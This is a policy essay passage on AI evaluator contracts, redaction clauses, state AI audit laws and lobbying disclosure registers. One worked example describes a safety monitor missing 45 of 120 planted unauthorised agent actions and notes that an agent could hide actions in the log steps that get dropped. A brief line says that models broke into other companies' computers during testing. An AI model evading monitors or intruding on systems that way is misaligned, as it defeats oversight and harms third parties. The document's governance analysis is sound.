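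A redaction statement prevents readers from mistaking a censored report for a complete one. It slightly disadvantages the developer, because a competitor that reads "details of a training method removed" learns that there is a method worth hiding. Evaluators don't always have the right to make one. METR and Redwood had that right in some earlier evaluations but not in the monitoring review, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

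### A sample clause and a difficult finding

The following clause combines a deadline, a closed list and a redaction statement.

> The Company may require the Evaluator to remove only (a) personal data; (b) privileged legal advice; (c) technical detail that would let a skilled reader copy an unpublished method; and (d) technical detail that would let a reader defeat a safeguard still in use. The Company may not remove the fact that a safeguard failed, how often it failed, or how serious the Evaluator considers the failure. Within ten working days of receiving a draft, the Company must identify each passage it wants removed, name its category and offer wording that preserves the finding. The Evaluator may publish after that time. The Evaluator will mark each removal, name its category, and state whether a conclusion depends on the removed material and whether the Evaluator accepts the reason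 for removing it.

Suppose an evaluator plants 120 unauthorised actions among the work of a company's AI agents, and the monitor misses 45 of them (37.5%). The evaluator traces the misses to how the company shortens the agents' logs before the monitor reads them. The company keeps only the steps at which the model's internal activity departs from a learned baseline. It invented this method, which saves a lot of computing power, and no competitor knows about it.

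One sentence in the draft report gives the monitor's failure rate and describes the company's unpublished method for shortening agents' logs. The company asks to remove the whole sentence as a trade secret, but the clause lets it remove only the description of the method. The published version might read: "The monitor missed 45 of the 120 unauthorised actions we planted, because of how the company shortens agents' logs. [Detail of an unpublished method removed under 1(c). Our explanation of the cause depends on this detail. We accept the company's reason for removing it.]"

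Readers learn that the monitor failed and how often, but they can't check the explanation or tell whether other companies' monitors have the same weakness. Competitors learn that the company shortens its logs, which is a modest loss. The description also falls under 1(d) while the flaw remains, because an agent or attacker that knew which steps disappear could hide its actions in them.

With a right to approve the report, the company could have insisted on a sentence like "monitoring coverage could be improved in some settings", which is true but nearly useless. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI would rule out removing the finding merely because it was unfavourable, but it allows OpenAI to redact confidential evidence behind a conclusion, so the figures 45 and 120 might disappear. Paragraph 2 of the sample clause keeps the figures in, but that would give customers and people suing the company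 a precise failure rate, and some companies would refuse to sign for that reason.

The clause would not have settled the dispute over METR's November assessment of Anthropic. Paragraph 2 would not have protected most of the evidence, because it concerned the speed of research and its causes rather than the failure of a safeguard. Evidence about the causes of the acceleration could fall under 1(c), although paragraph 4 would at least have let METR say which cuts it accepted.

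### Legal claims, escalation and termination

Researchers began asking for legal protection well before companies admitted evaluators to their offices. In March 2024 more than 200 people signed an open letter asking AI companies for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people for responsible research, according to ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks*. They said that rules against misuse also discouraged honest testing, because researchers who tried to make a model misbehave might lose their accounts or face a lawsuit. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) reports that many speakers at a workshop that October supported the idea.

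An embedded evaluator has permission to test, but also knows far more secrets and has signed an NDA, so the main legal danger is a claim that its report breached the contract. Charnock and colleagues recommend that the developer promise not to sue over good-faith work within the agreed scope, or over findings reported through the agreed process. Without that promise, an evaluator with a small budget may avoid a risky test or tone down a conclusion. By making it, the developer gives up the right to compensation if a good-faith test causes damage, for example by disrupting a live monitoring system.

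Such a promise binds only the developer. If a model under test broke into another company's computers, as models from several developers did in 2026, that company could still sue the evaluator. A court could also order the evaluator to hand over its files. The contract can require the evaluator to warn the developer and ask the court to seal sensitive material, but it can't override a court order or an employee's legal right to report wrongdoing.

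Publication may be too slow for an urgent danger, so a contract should also specify whom the evaluator tells first. In the March pilot, Anthropic fixed one of the bugs METR found in less than 24 hours, but METR's account describes no formal process to follow if the company declined to act. Charnock and colleagues propose sending findings to a senior employee responsible for safety, and serious or unresolved ones to the board or another oversight body. This stops the team under examination from burying a problem. It also prevents directors from later saying they did not know, which increases the company's legal exposure. Charnock and colleagues also recommend further escalation to a government body, but acknowledge that companies may not accept this while assessments are voluntary.

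Termination terms determine whether a company can escape the other clauses by ending the agreement. Charnock and colleagues describe a compromise in which the developer may block the findings but the public still learns the purpose and dates of the assessment. In the worked example at the start, this would let readers distinguish the 75 models with blocked reports from the 500 that nobody tested. A stronger clause would also let the evaluator publish what it had found before the company left, subject to the usual redactions. Leaving would then look bad even if the company had a decent reason, such as a security lapse by the evaluator, so the company should be free to publish its reason too.

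### What state laws require

No federal law covers what these contracts leave out. State laws mostly require companies to describe any use of outside evaluators, without requiring them to use any.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Must a developer hire an outsider? | What it must disclose about outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No | Its approach to using third parties, and how far they took part in assessing a new model |
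| New York RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025 and later amended; due to take effect on January 1, 2027 | No | Its approach to using third parties |
| Illinois SB 315 | Charnock and colleagues count it among regulatory requirements | Yes, for a yearly compliance audit | Its approach to using third parties |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed on September 9, 2026; registration of auditors becomes compulsory later | No | Nothing new; the state publishes details of registered auditors |

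California's SB 53 applies its fullest duties to large frontier developers. Each must publish a safety framework that explains how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. When it releases a new model, it must also summarise how far outside evaluators were involved. A company that used none can comply by saying so, which is still useful because readers don't have to guess. New York's amended act follows California's approach.

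Evaluation contracts could also borrow California's rule on redactions, which covers a developer's own documents but not an evaluator's report. A developer may cut trade secrets and security details from the documents SB 53 requires, but it must describe the nature of each cut and the reason for it, as far as it can without revealing what was cut, and keep the full text for five years. Developers also send the state's emergency office summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, every three months by default, but the public does not see them.

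Illinois's SB 315 goes further, requiring a large developer to hire a third party each year for "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section", as quoted by Charnock and colleagues. The auditor therefore checks whether the company obeys the section, including its duties concerning the safety framework, rather than whether its models are safe. The requirement to hire an auditor does not by itself oblige the company to publish everything the auditor finds.

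A compliance audit can hold a company only to the promises it has made. OpenAI's framework says it will work with third parties on evaluations "when available and feasible", and Google DeepMind's says it uses external evaluations "as appropriate". An auditor might have to pass a company that used no outside evaluators all year if the company gave a plausible reason. But an auditor with access to internal records could discover that a company had ignored a clear promise, which someone reading only the published framework could not.

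The two newer California laws regulate AI auditors but do not require any developer to get an audit, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* could suggest otherwise, both in its title and in its quote from Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, that industry can't "grade its own homework". From January 1, 2029, only registered auditors may check an AI company's internal controls for compliance with state law, although the governor has since moved some of the deadlines forward by about a year.

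Registered auditors may not review their own earlier work or take on work where a financial or other interest would probably impair their objectivity. They can't assign anyone who was responsible at the company for the subject of the audit within the previous 12 months. Each report must state its scope, results and supporting documentation. Auditors may apply for a higher, voluntary status as an "independent verification organisation". According to Mondaq, an audit can help a company reduce its legal liability for harm, which gives companies a reason to buy one, and perhaps to look for a lenient auditor.

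These rules would probably not apply to most of METR's work, which assesses how dangerous a model or practice is, not whether the company obeys California law. They would matter for an audit of an SB 53 framework.

Governor Gavin Newsom suggested a much stronger system nine days after signing the laws. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) describes an executive order that gave experts two months to advise on changes to state law. One proposal would require frontier developers to host a designated verification organisation in their offices for regular audits. This requirement would need new legislation.

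### The comparison with bank examiners

Resident bank examiners have legal powers that METR's team lacks, although Anthropic compares the two. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, stations examiners permanently at those with more than $500 billion in assets. The law entitles examiners to enter a bank and question its officers under oath. A bank that dislikes a finding can't end the arrangement for that reason.

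METR's team has no such rights. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs also objected in Global Security Mag that large banks get whole teams, rotating staff and decades of procedure. More people would help METR cover more of the company, but would not give it the power to insist on seeing a document.

Charnock and colleagues also draw a comparison with the meat industry, where the contrast is even sharper. An American slaughterhouse may not operate without a federal inspector present, so a company that expels the inspector has to stop work, whereas an AI developer that ends an evaluator's access can continue training models.

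Bank supervision also shows that examiners can stay independent of the companies that fund them. National banks pay fees that fund the agency examining them, but they can't choose their examiners or withhold the fees after a bad review. Senior examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. A pooled fund for AI assessments could separate paying from choosing in the same way, without giving evaluators legal power over developers.

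The bank model is worse on publication, however, because examiners' reports are confidential and banks generally may not reveal them either. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed in March 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Its depositors had not been able to read them. Regulators defend the secrecy because news of a weakness can start a run on a bank. AI developers face no exact equivalent of a bank run, although an unrepaired security flaw is a similar reason to delay publication.

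METR can tell the public that Anthropic has a problem but can't order Anthropic to fix it, while a bank examiner's agency can order a fix, though the public may never hear about it. A law that copied only the examiners' powers would give regulators better information but leave outsiders with little more than they have now. California's proposal for on-site verifiers would therefore need a duty to publish as well as a right to enter. It would also need to specify who chooses the verifier, since a company that could choose and replace its own would keep much of the control it has under voluntary contracts.

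## Registers and company logs that record each contact

A developer that objects to having to publish its audits will probably tell officials before it tells the public. In Washington, its quarterly lobbying report may show little more than that it lobbied on AI. Canada and Ireland require companies to name the officials they lobbied, and Ireland also requires them to state what they hoped to achieve.

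### Canada's monthly reports

Under the Government of Canada's *Lobbying Act* (1985), a company's most senior paid employee, usually the chief executive, files for everyone who lobbies on its behalf. The company has to register once its employees' combined lobbying would make up a "significant part" of one employee's duties. Since January 19, 2026, the commissioner of lobbying, who runs the registry, has interpreted this as eight hours in any four weeks. The threshold used to be 32 hours a month, according to State and Federal Communications' *Canada's Lobbyist Threshold for Organizations and Corporations Lowered* (2026).

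The eight hours include preparation. *Significant part of duties registration threshold for organizations and corporations*, from the Office of the Commissioner of Lobbying of Canada, gives an example in which one employee spends three hours on a letter to an official, two others spend three hours between them on an information package, and four people attend a half-hour meeting, which counts as two hours. The total is eight hours, so the company must register. Under the American 20% test, probably none of these employees would be a lobbyist.

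A company has two months to register. It must list the bills, policies and government bodies involved, and name every senior officer who lobbies at all. A chief executive who phones a minister just once should therefore be listed, whereas an American report could leave that person out.

By the 15th of each month, a registered company also reports its conversations from the month before with ministers, their staff, members of parliament and senior civil servants. Each report gives the official's name, the date and the subject. The commissioner's *Frequently asked questions* explains what companies can leave out:

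- emails, letters and chance conversations, because the duty covers only "oral and arranged" communications
- conversations about laws or policy that an official initiated, unless they also covered a grant or other financial benefit
- conversations with civil servants below the rank of assistant deputy minister or its equivalent
- questions about how an existing law applies, which do not count as lobbying at all

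Google Canada made 152 reported communications in a year, the latest on July 30, 2026, according to the *Google Canada* page on Lobbied Canada, an unofficial website that copies the registry. Google's registered subjects include possible AI regulation, a fund that helps pay for computing power, and Canada's voluntary code of conduct for generative AI, as well as broadcasting, immigration, copyright and tax. Companies' monthly reports need not name the bill they discussed, as the campaign group Democracy Watch points out, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 152 communications were about AI. The Logic's *The room where it happens* notes that this problem gets worse as a company's interests grow.

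Meta reported only four communications in a year. In its registration, reproduced in Lobbied Canada's *Meta Platforms*, the company says its engagement is "often at the request of government and parliamentarians". The figures can't show whether Meta lobbied much less than Google or whether officials contacted it first, in which case it usually wouldn't have had to report the contact.

Readers can also search the registry by official. Lobbied Canada's *Evan Solomon* lists 127 communications in a year with Canada's AI minister. Three were with the Canadian developer Cohere, whose registered subjects include giving expert help to Canada's AI safety institute. Readers can see that Cohere has been lobbying the minister while offering to help a government body that examines AI safety, but they can't see what Cohere asked for.

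The reports also give more detail about whom a company met than about who represented it. In one entry in the commissioner's *Recent Monthly Communication Reports*, the carmaker FCA Canada names six people it met on December 10, 2025, including the industry minister, and lists the subject as "Industry, International Trade". The registry adds the name of the company's senior officer to every such report, whether or not that person attended, and does not require the names of other company staff who were present.

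The commissioner can ask officials to confirm or correct what companies report about them, which gives companies some reason to be accurate. Under the Lobbying Act, a person who fails to file or knowingly misleads the commissioner can face a fine of up to C$200,000 and two years in prison. Actual penalties have been much lighter. In older parliamentary testimony on openparliament.ca, a member of the commissioner's staff counted four convictions, the first of which led to a C$7,500 fine in 2013. *Exploring the Influence of Big Tech Lobbying on Canadian Tech Policy* (Black, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that no technology company has faced a formal charge.

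### Ireland's returns

Ireland matters for AI policy partly because Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all have offices in Dublin. Its *Regulation of Lobbying Act 2015* sets no minimum number of hours, so a single email to a minister can require an entry. The duty to file applies to employers with more than ten full-time employees, industry and advocacy bodies with at least one, and anyone who lobbies about land zoning, according to Mondaq's *The Regulation of Lobbying Act 2015*. Professional lobbyists working for these clients must also file.

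The act covers written and spoken communications, as the law firm William Fry explains in *Regulation of Lobbying Act 2015* (2015). The officials it covers include ministers, members of parliament, the top two ranks of the civil service and special advisers. British departments do not publish special advisers' meetings with companies. Under the act, companies do not have to report purely factual answers to an official's questions, or communications about carrying out an existing policy.

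Ireland also lets members of an official working group discuss policy without filing returns, but only if the group follows a transparency code and publishes its membership, agendas and minutes. Such an exemption would have been useful in the case of the American health officials' chat room.

Lobbyists file returns within 21 days of the end of each four-month period. PRII's *Lobbying Legislation Members Summary* (2015), written for public relations professionals, lists the main fields: the official, the subject, the type and extent of the lobbying, and the person mainly responsible for it. The company must also state the result it sought. It does not have to give the date of each contact, so it might report one meeting and two to five emails over four months.

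In Ireland, a registered company that did no lobbying must file a return saying so, according to Mondaq's *Lobbying and Legislating*. A lack of reported lobbying is therefore more informative there than in Canada, where a company with nothing new to report can go about five months without filing. ByrneWallace's *Regulation of Lobbying* explains that a late return brings a €200 fine and that serious breaches can lead to prison. But officials have no duty to check what lobbyists write about them, according to the Standards in Public Office Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A company that had asked for no audits could describe its aim as "a proportionate audit regime", and the official would not have to object.

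### One meeting under five sets of rules

Suppose a developer's chief executive meets a minister on March 10 and asks that a yearly independent audit become voluntary. The company requested the meeting and has registered wherever the law requires. In the United States the official is the secretary of commerce, and in the EU it is a commissioner. The chief executive spends too little time lobbying to count as a lobbyist under American law.

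| Jurisdiction | Latest date for publication or filing | What the public learns | Does the request appear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | March 24 | Commissioner, company, date, place and subject | Possibly, if the minutes record it |
| Canada | April 15 | Minister, company, date and broad subject | No |
| United States | April 20 | Total spending; the department only if a registered lobbyist also contacted it | No |
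| Ireland | May 21 | Minister, company, subject, intended result, type of contact and person responsible | Yes, if the company describes it honestly |
| Britain | June 30 | Minister, company, date and a one-line purpose | Probably not |

If the minister dropped the audit duty on April 1, only the EU entry would be sure to appear in time for critics to respond. The Irish return would be the most useful for reconstructing what had happened, but it would come seven weeks too late to affect the decision. An ideal rule would combine the fields in the Irish return with the EU's two-week deadline.

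Small changes to the facts would change which records have to include the contact. If the chief executive had made the request by email, the Irish return would still have to include it, but the Canadian monthly report and the British and EU meeting lists would not. If the minister had proposed the meeting, the company would not have to report it in Canada.

### Calendars, lists and letters

Officials can also publish their own records, as ministers in New Zealand do with their diaries. A diary can include meetings with companies too small to register, and reporters can compare it with the filings of companies that do register. Officials can still describe meetings vaguely or leave out informal calls, but omissions are easier to find when both the official and the company report their contacts.

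Sometimes an official announces a meeting. In April 2026, Solomon told Global News about a meeting with Anthropic that morning on safety, security and Canada's interests. The announcement came much sooner than any register entry would have, but the minister chose what to disclose. The registry could have recorded the meeting only if Anthropic had registered, because an unregistered company cannot file a monthly report.

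A list of contacts about a particular bill is more useful because readers do not have to guess which meetings concerned it. In November 2023, after a parliamentary committee demanded details, Canada's industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne (2023), released a list of 314 meetings on Bill C-27, which would have regulated AI and privacy. The list gives the organisation, the date and the officials present. Microsoft appears in 16 entries, Cohere in seven and Anthropic in one, for a roundtable with five other companies.

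The list also includes one OpenAI meeting, held on May 15, 2023 with two officials below the rank of assistant deputy minister. The registry would not normally have required a report of that meeting. Champagne attended only two of the 314 meetings, so a record limited to ministers would have left out nearly all of them.

The list does not show what anyone asked for. Champagne wrote that the meetings had helped inform his amendments, but a reader cannot match an amendment to a company. The list also came after he had proposed the changes. A legislature could fix both problems by requiring a bill's sponsor to publish each contact and any written request before a committee votes on the bill.

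Briefing papers can also reveal what the government wanted from a meeting, which a register entry reading "AI investment" would not. *Bilateral* (2026), by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, is a briefing for Dario Amodei's meeting with the Australian government in Delhi in February 2026. The department later released it in its disclosure log. Officials hoped that Anthropic would make major investments in Australia and cover the cost of its demands on the electricity grid, as it had promised in the United States. They also wanted to understand Anthropic's difficulties with Australian copyright law and what alternatives to changing the Copyright Act it had explored.

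The best record of a company's request is usually the text it sent. In July 2024, Anthropic wrote to a California legislator proposing changes to SB 1047, an AI safety bill. The letter became public while the bill was still before the legislature, so readers could compare it with the amendments that followed. OpenAI's 2022 paper on the EU's AI Act became public only after the European Parliament had voted on its version of the law. Officials could easily publish such submissions as they arrive.

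### What companies could publish themselves

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta do not appear to publish logs of their individual meetings with officials. OpenAI and Anthropic have published some of their policy submissions, including their March 2025 recommendations for the American government's AI Action Plan. The other three publish information about their political activity and trade groups.

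A useful log would need little detail. For the invented meeting, the company could write: "On March 10, our chief executive met the minister and asked for the yearly audit to become voluntary, because of its cost." It could attach any document it left at the meeting. The company already keeps much of this information in calendars and notes, and must collect it anyway in countries with good registers.

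A company could leave its most awkward meetings out of its log, and readers would not know unless an official's diary or another participant exposed the gap. A log is therefore most credible in a country where officials publish their own contacts, but it also adds the least information there. In the United States it would add a lot, though readers would have to trust the company more.

Shareholders can press for more disclosure, and some have filed proposals on lobbying at Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. In such proposals, investors generally ask about spending, trade groups and whether lobbying matches the company's stated policies, not about each meeting. Even if a proposal passes, it usually doesn't bind the board.

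Vote totals at Alphabet and Meta are hard to interpret because the founders hold shares with extra votes. Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61% of the votes at Meta. If every shareholder voted and a proposal won 20% of all votes, about 51% of the votes he doesn't control would have supported it. Microsoft has no controlling shareholder, so its totals reflect investors' opinion more directly. In November 2025, the staff of the US securities regulator stopped reviewing most requests to exclude proposals for the coming season, which gave companies more freedom to leave them off the ballot.

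### Whether disclosure changes lobbying

Research on this question is fairly thin, and most of it concerns American states. David Lowery and Virginia Gray's 1997 article, *How Some Rules Just Don't Matter*, compared states with strict and lenient lobbying rules and found that strictness made little difference to how many organisations lobbied. This is some evidence that registration does not drive groups away, though it does not show whether the groups behaved differently.

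In *Lobbying Regulations and Political Equality in the American States* (2015), Patrick Flavin compared each state's policies with the opinions of its richer and poorer residents. He found that policy reflected the two groups' views more equally in states with stricter lobbying rules, which fits the idea that disclosure limits the influence of money. But these states may differ in other ways, and their rules often combine disclosure with limits on gifts and on jobs after government service, so the study cannot show that recording each contact would have the same effect.

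Other work suggests that many people who lobby avoid registering. Herschel Thomas and Timothy LaPira estimated in 2017 that for every registered lobbyist in Washington, roughly one unregistered person did similar work. This is a better argument for broadening the definition of lobbying than for abandoning disclosure.

Black and colleagues partly blame an industry-centred process for the failure of Canada's AI bill. Their four case studies suggest that the registry reveals too little, but they do not compare lobbying before and after a rule change. Canada's lower threshold would allow that comparison. A rise in reports would show only that companies were reporting more, so researchers would also need a source outside the registry, such as officials' diaries, to learn whether companies had changed whom they met or how.

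### The costs of recording more

Small organisations have the best case against detailed reporting, because a charity with one policy officer has to learn the same rules as Google. In *Surge In Federal Lobbying Registrations Projected With Lowered Registration Threshold* (2026), the law firm Gowling WLG expected many new registrations in Canada, and a small-business federation published a guide, *New Federal Lobbying Registry Rules Might Consider You a Lobbyist*.

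Reporting each contact takes a large developer little time. If each of Google Canada's 152 reports took 15 minutes, the total would be 38 hours, or about one working week a year. A law could require full contact reports from developers above a certain revenue or computing budget and a simpler form from everyone else. The number of employees is a poor threshold for AI companies. Ireland's rule would let a start-up with ten employees and a billion-dollar valuation lobby for itself without registering, but would require an advocacy group with one employee to register.

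Companies and officials may also speak less frankly if they expect publication. That is a good argument against releasing transcripts or publishing a briefing like Australia's before the meeting, which would have shown Anthropic what officials hoped to get. The argument is weak when the record would only show that a company wanted a clause removed, because such a request contains no trade secret. Ireland allows a delay of up to six months, with the regulator's approval, where publication could harm a business, according to Mondaq's *The Lobbying Act 2015*.

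Lobbyists may instead move to channels that the rules do not cover. Canada requires reports only of arranged conversations, so a company can avoid reporting a contact by sending an email or waiting for a minister's office to call. In *Modernizing the Lobbying Act* (2026), the commissioner recommended requiring reports of all lobbying of designated officials, whether written or spoken and whoever started it. She also wants companies to name everyone who took part, and directors general, the civil service rank just below those now covered, to count as designated officials. This last change would have covered at least some of the lower-level meetings on Bill C-27.

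Some lobbyists support similar changes in Britain. Mace Magazine's *Easy Wins, Empty Gains* reports that the Chartered Institute of Public Relations, a professional body, wants a single register that covers all lobbyists and every channel of communication, and a ban on disappearing messages about official business. Lobbyists who already have to register have an obvious interest in extending the requirement to companies' own staff, but the proposal would still close the largest gap in the British register, which is the omission of those staff.

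Rules about channels would not catch a company that lobbies through other people. Black and colleagues cite a report by civil society groups, which found that more than 20% of the 4,000 participants in EU workshops on the Digital Markets Act, a law on the largest online platforms, had not disclosed their ties to large technology companies. Canada's commissioner has proposed that registrants disclose who funds their lobbying above a set amount. This would expose a developer that paid a trade group to fight an audit law, but not one that funded the research of a sympathetic academic who then argued against the law.
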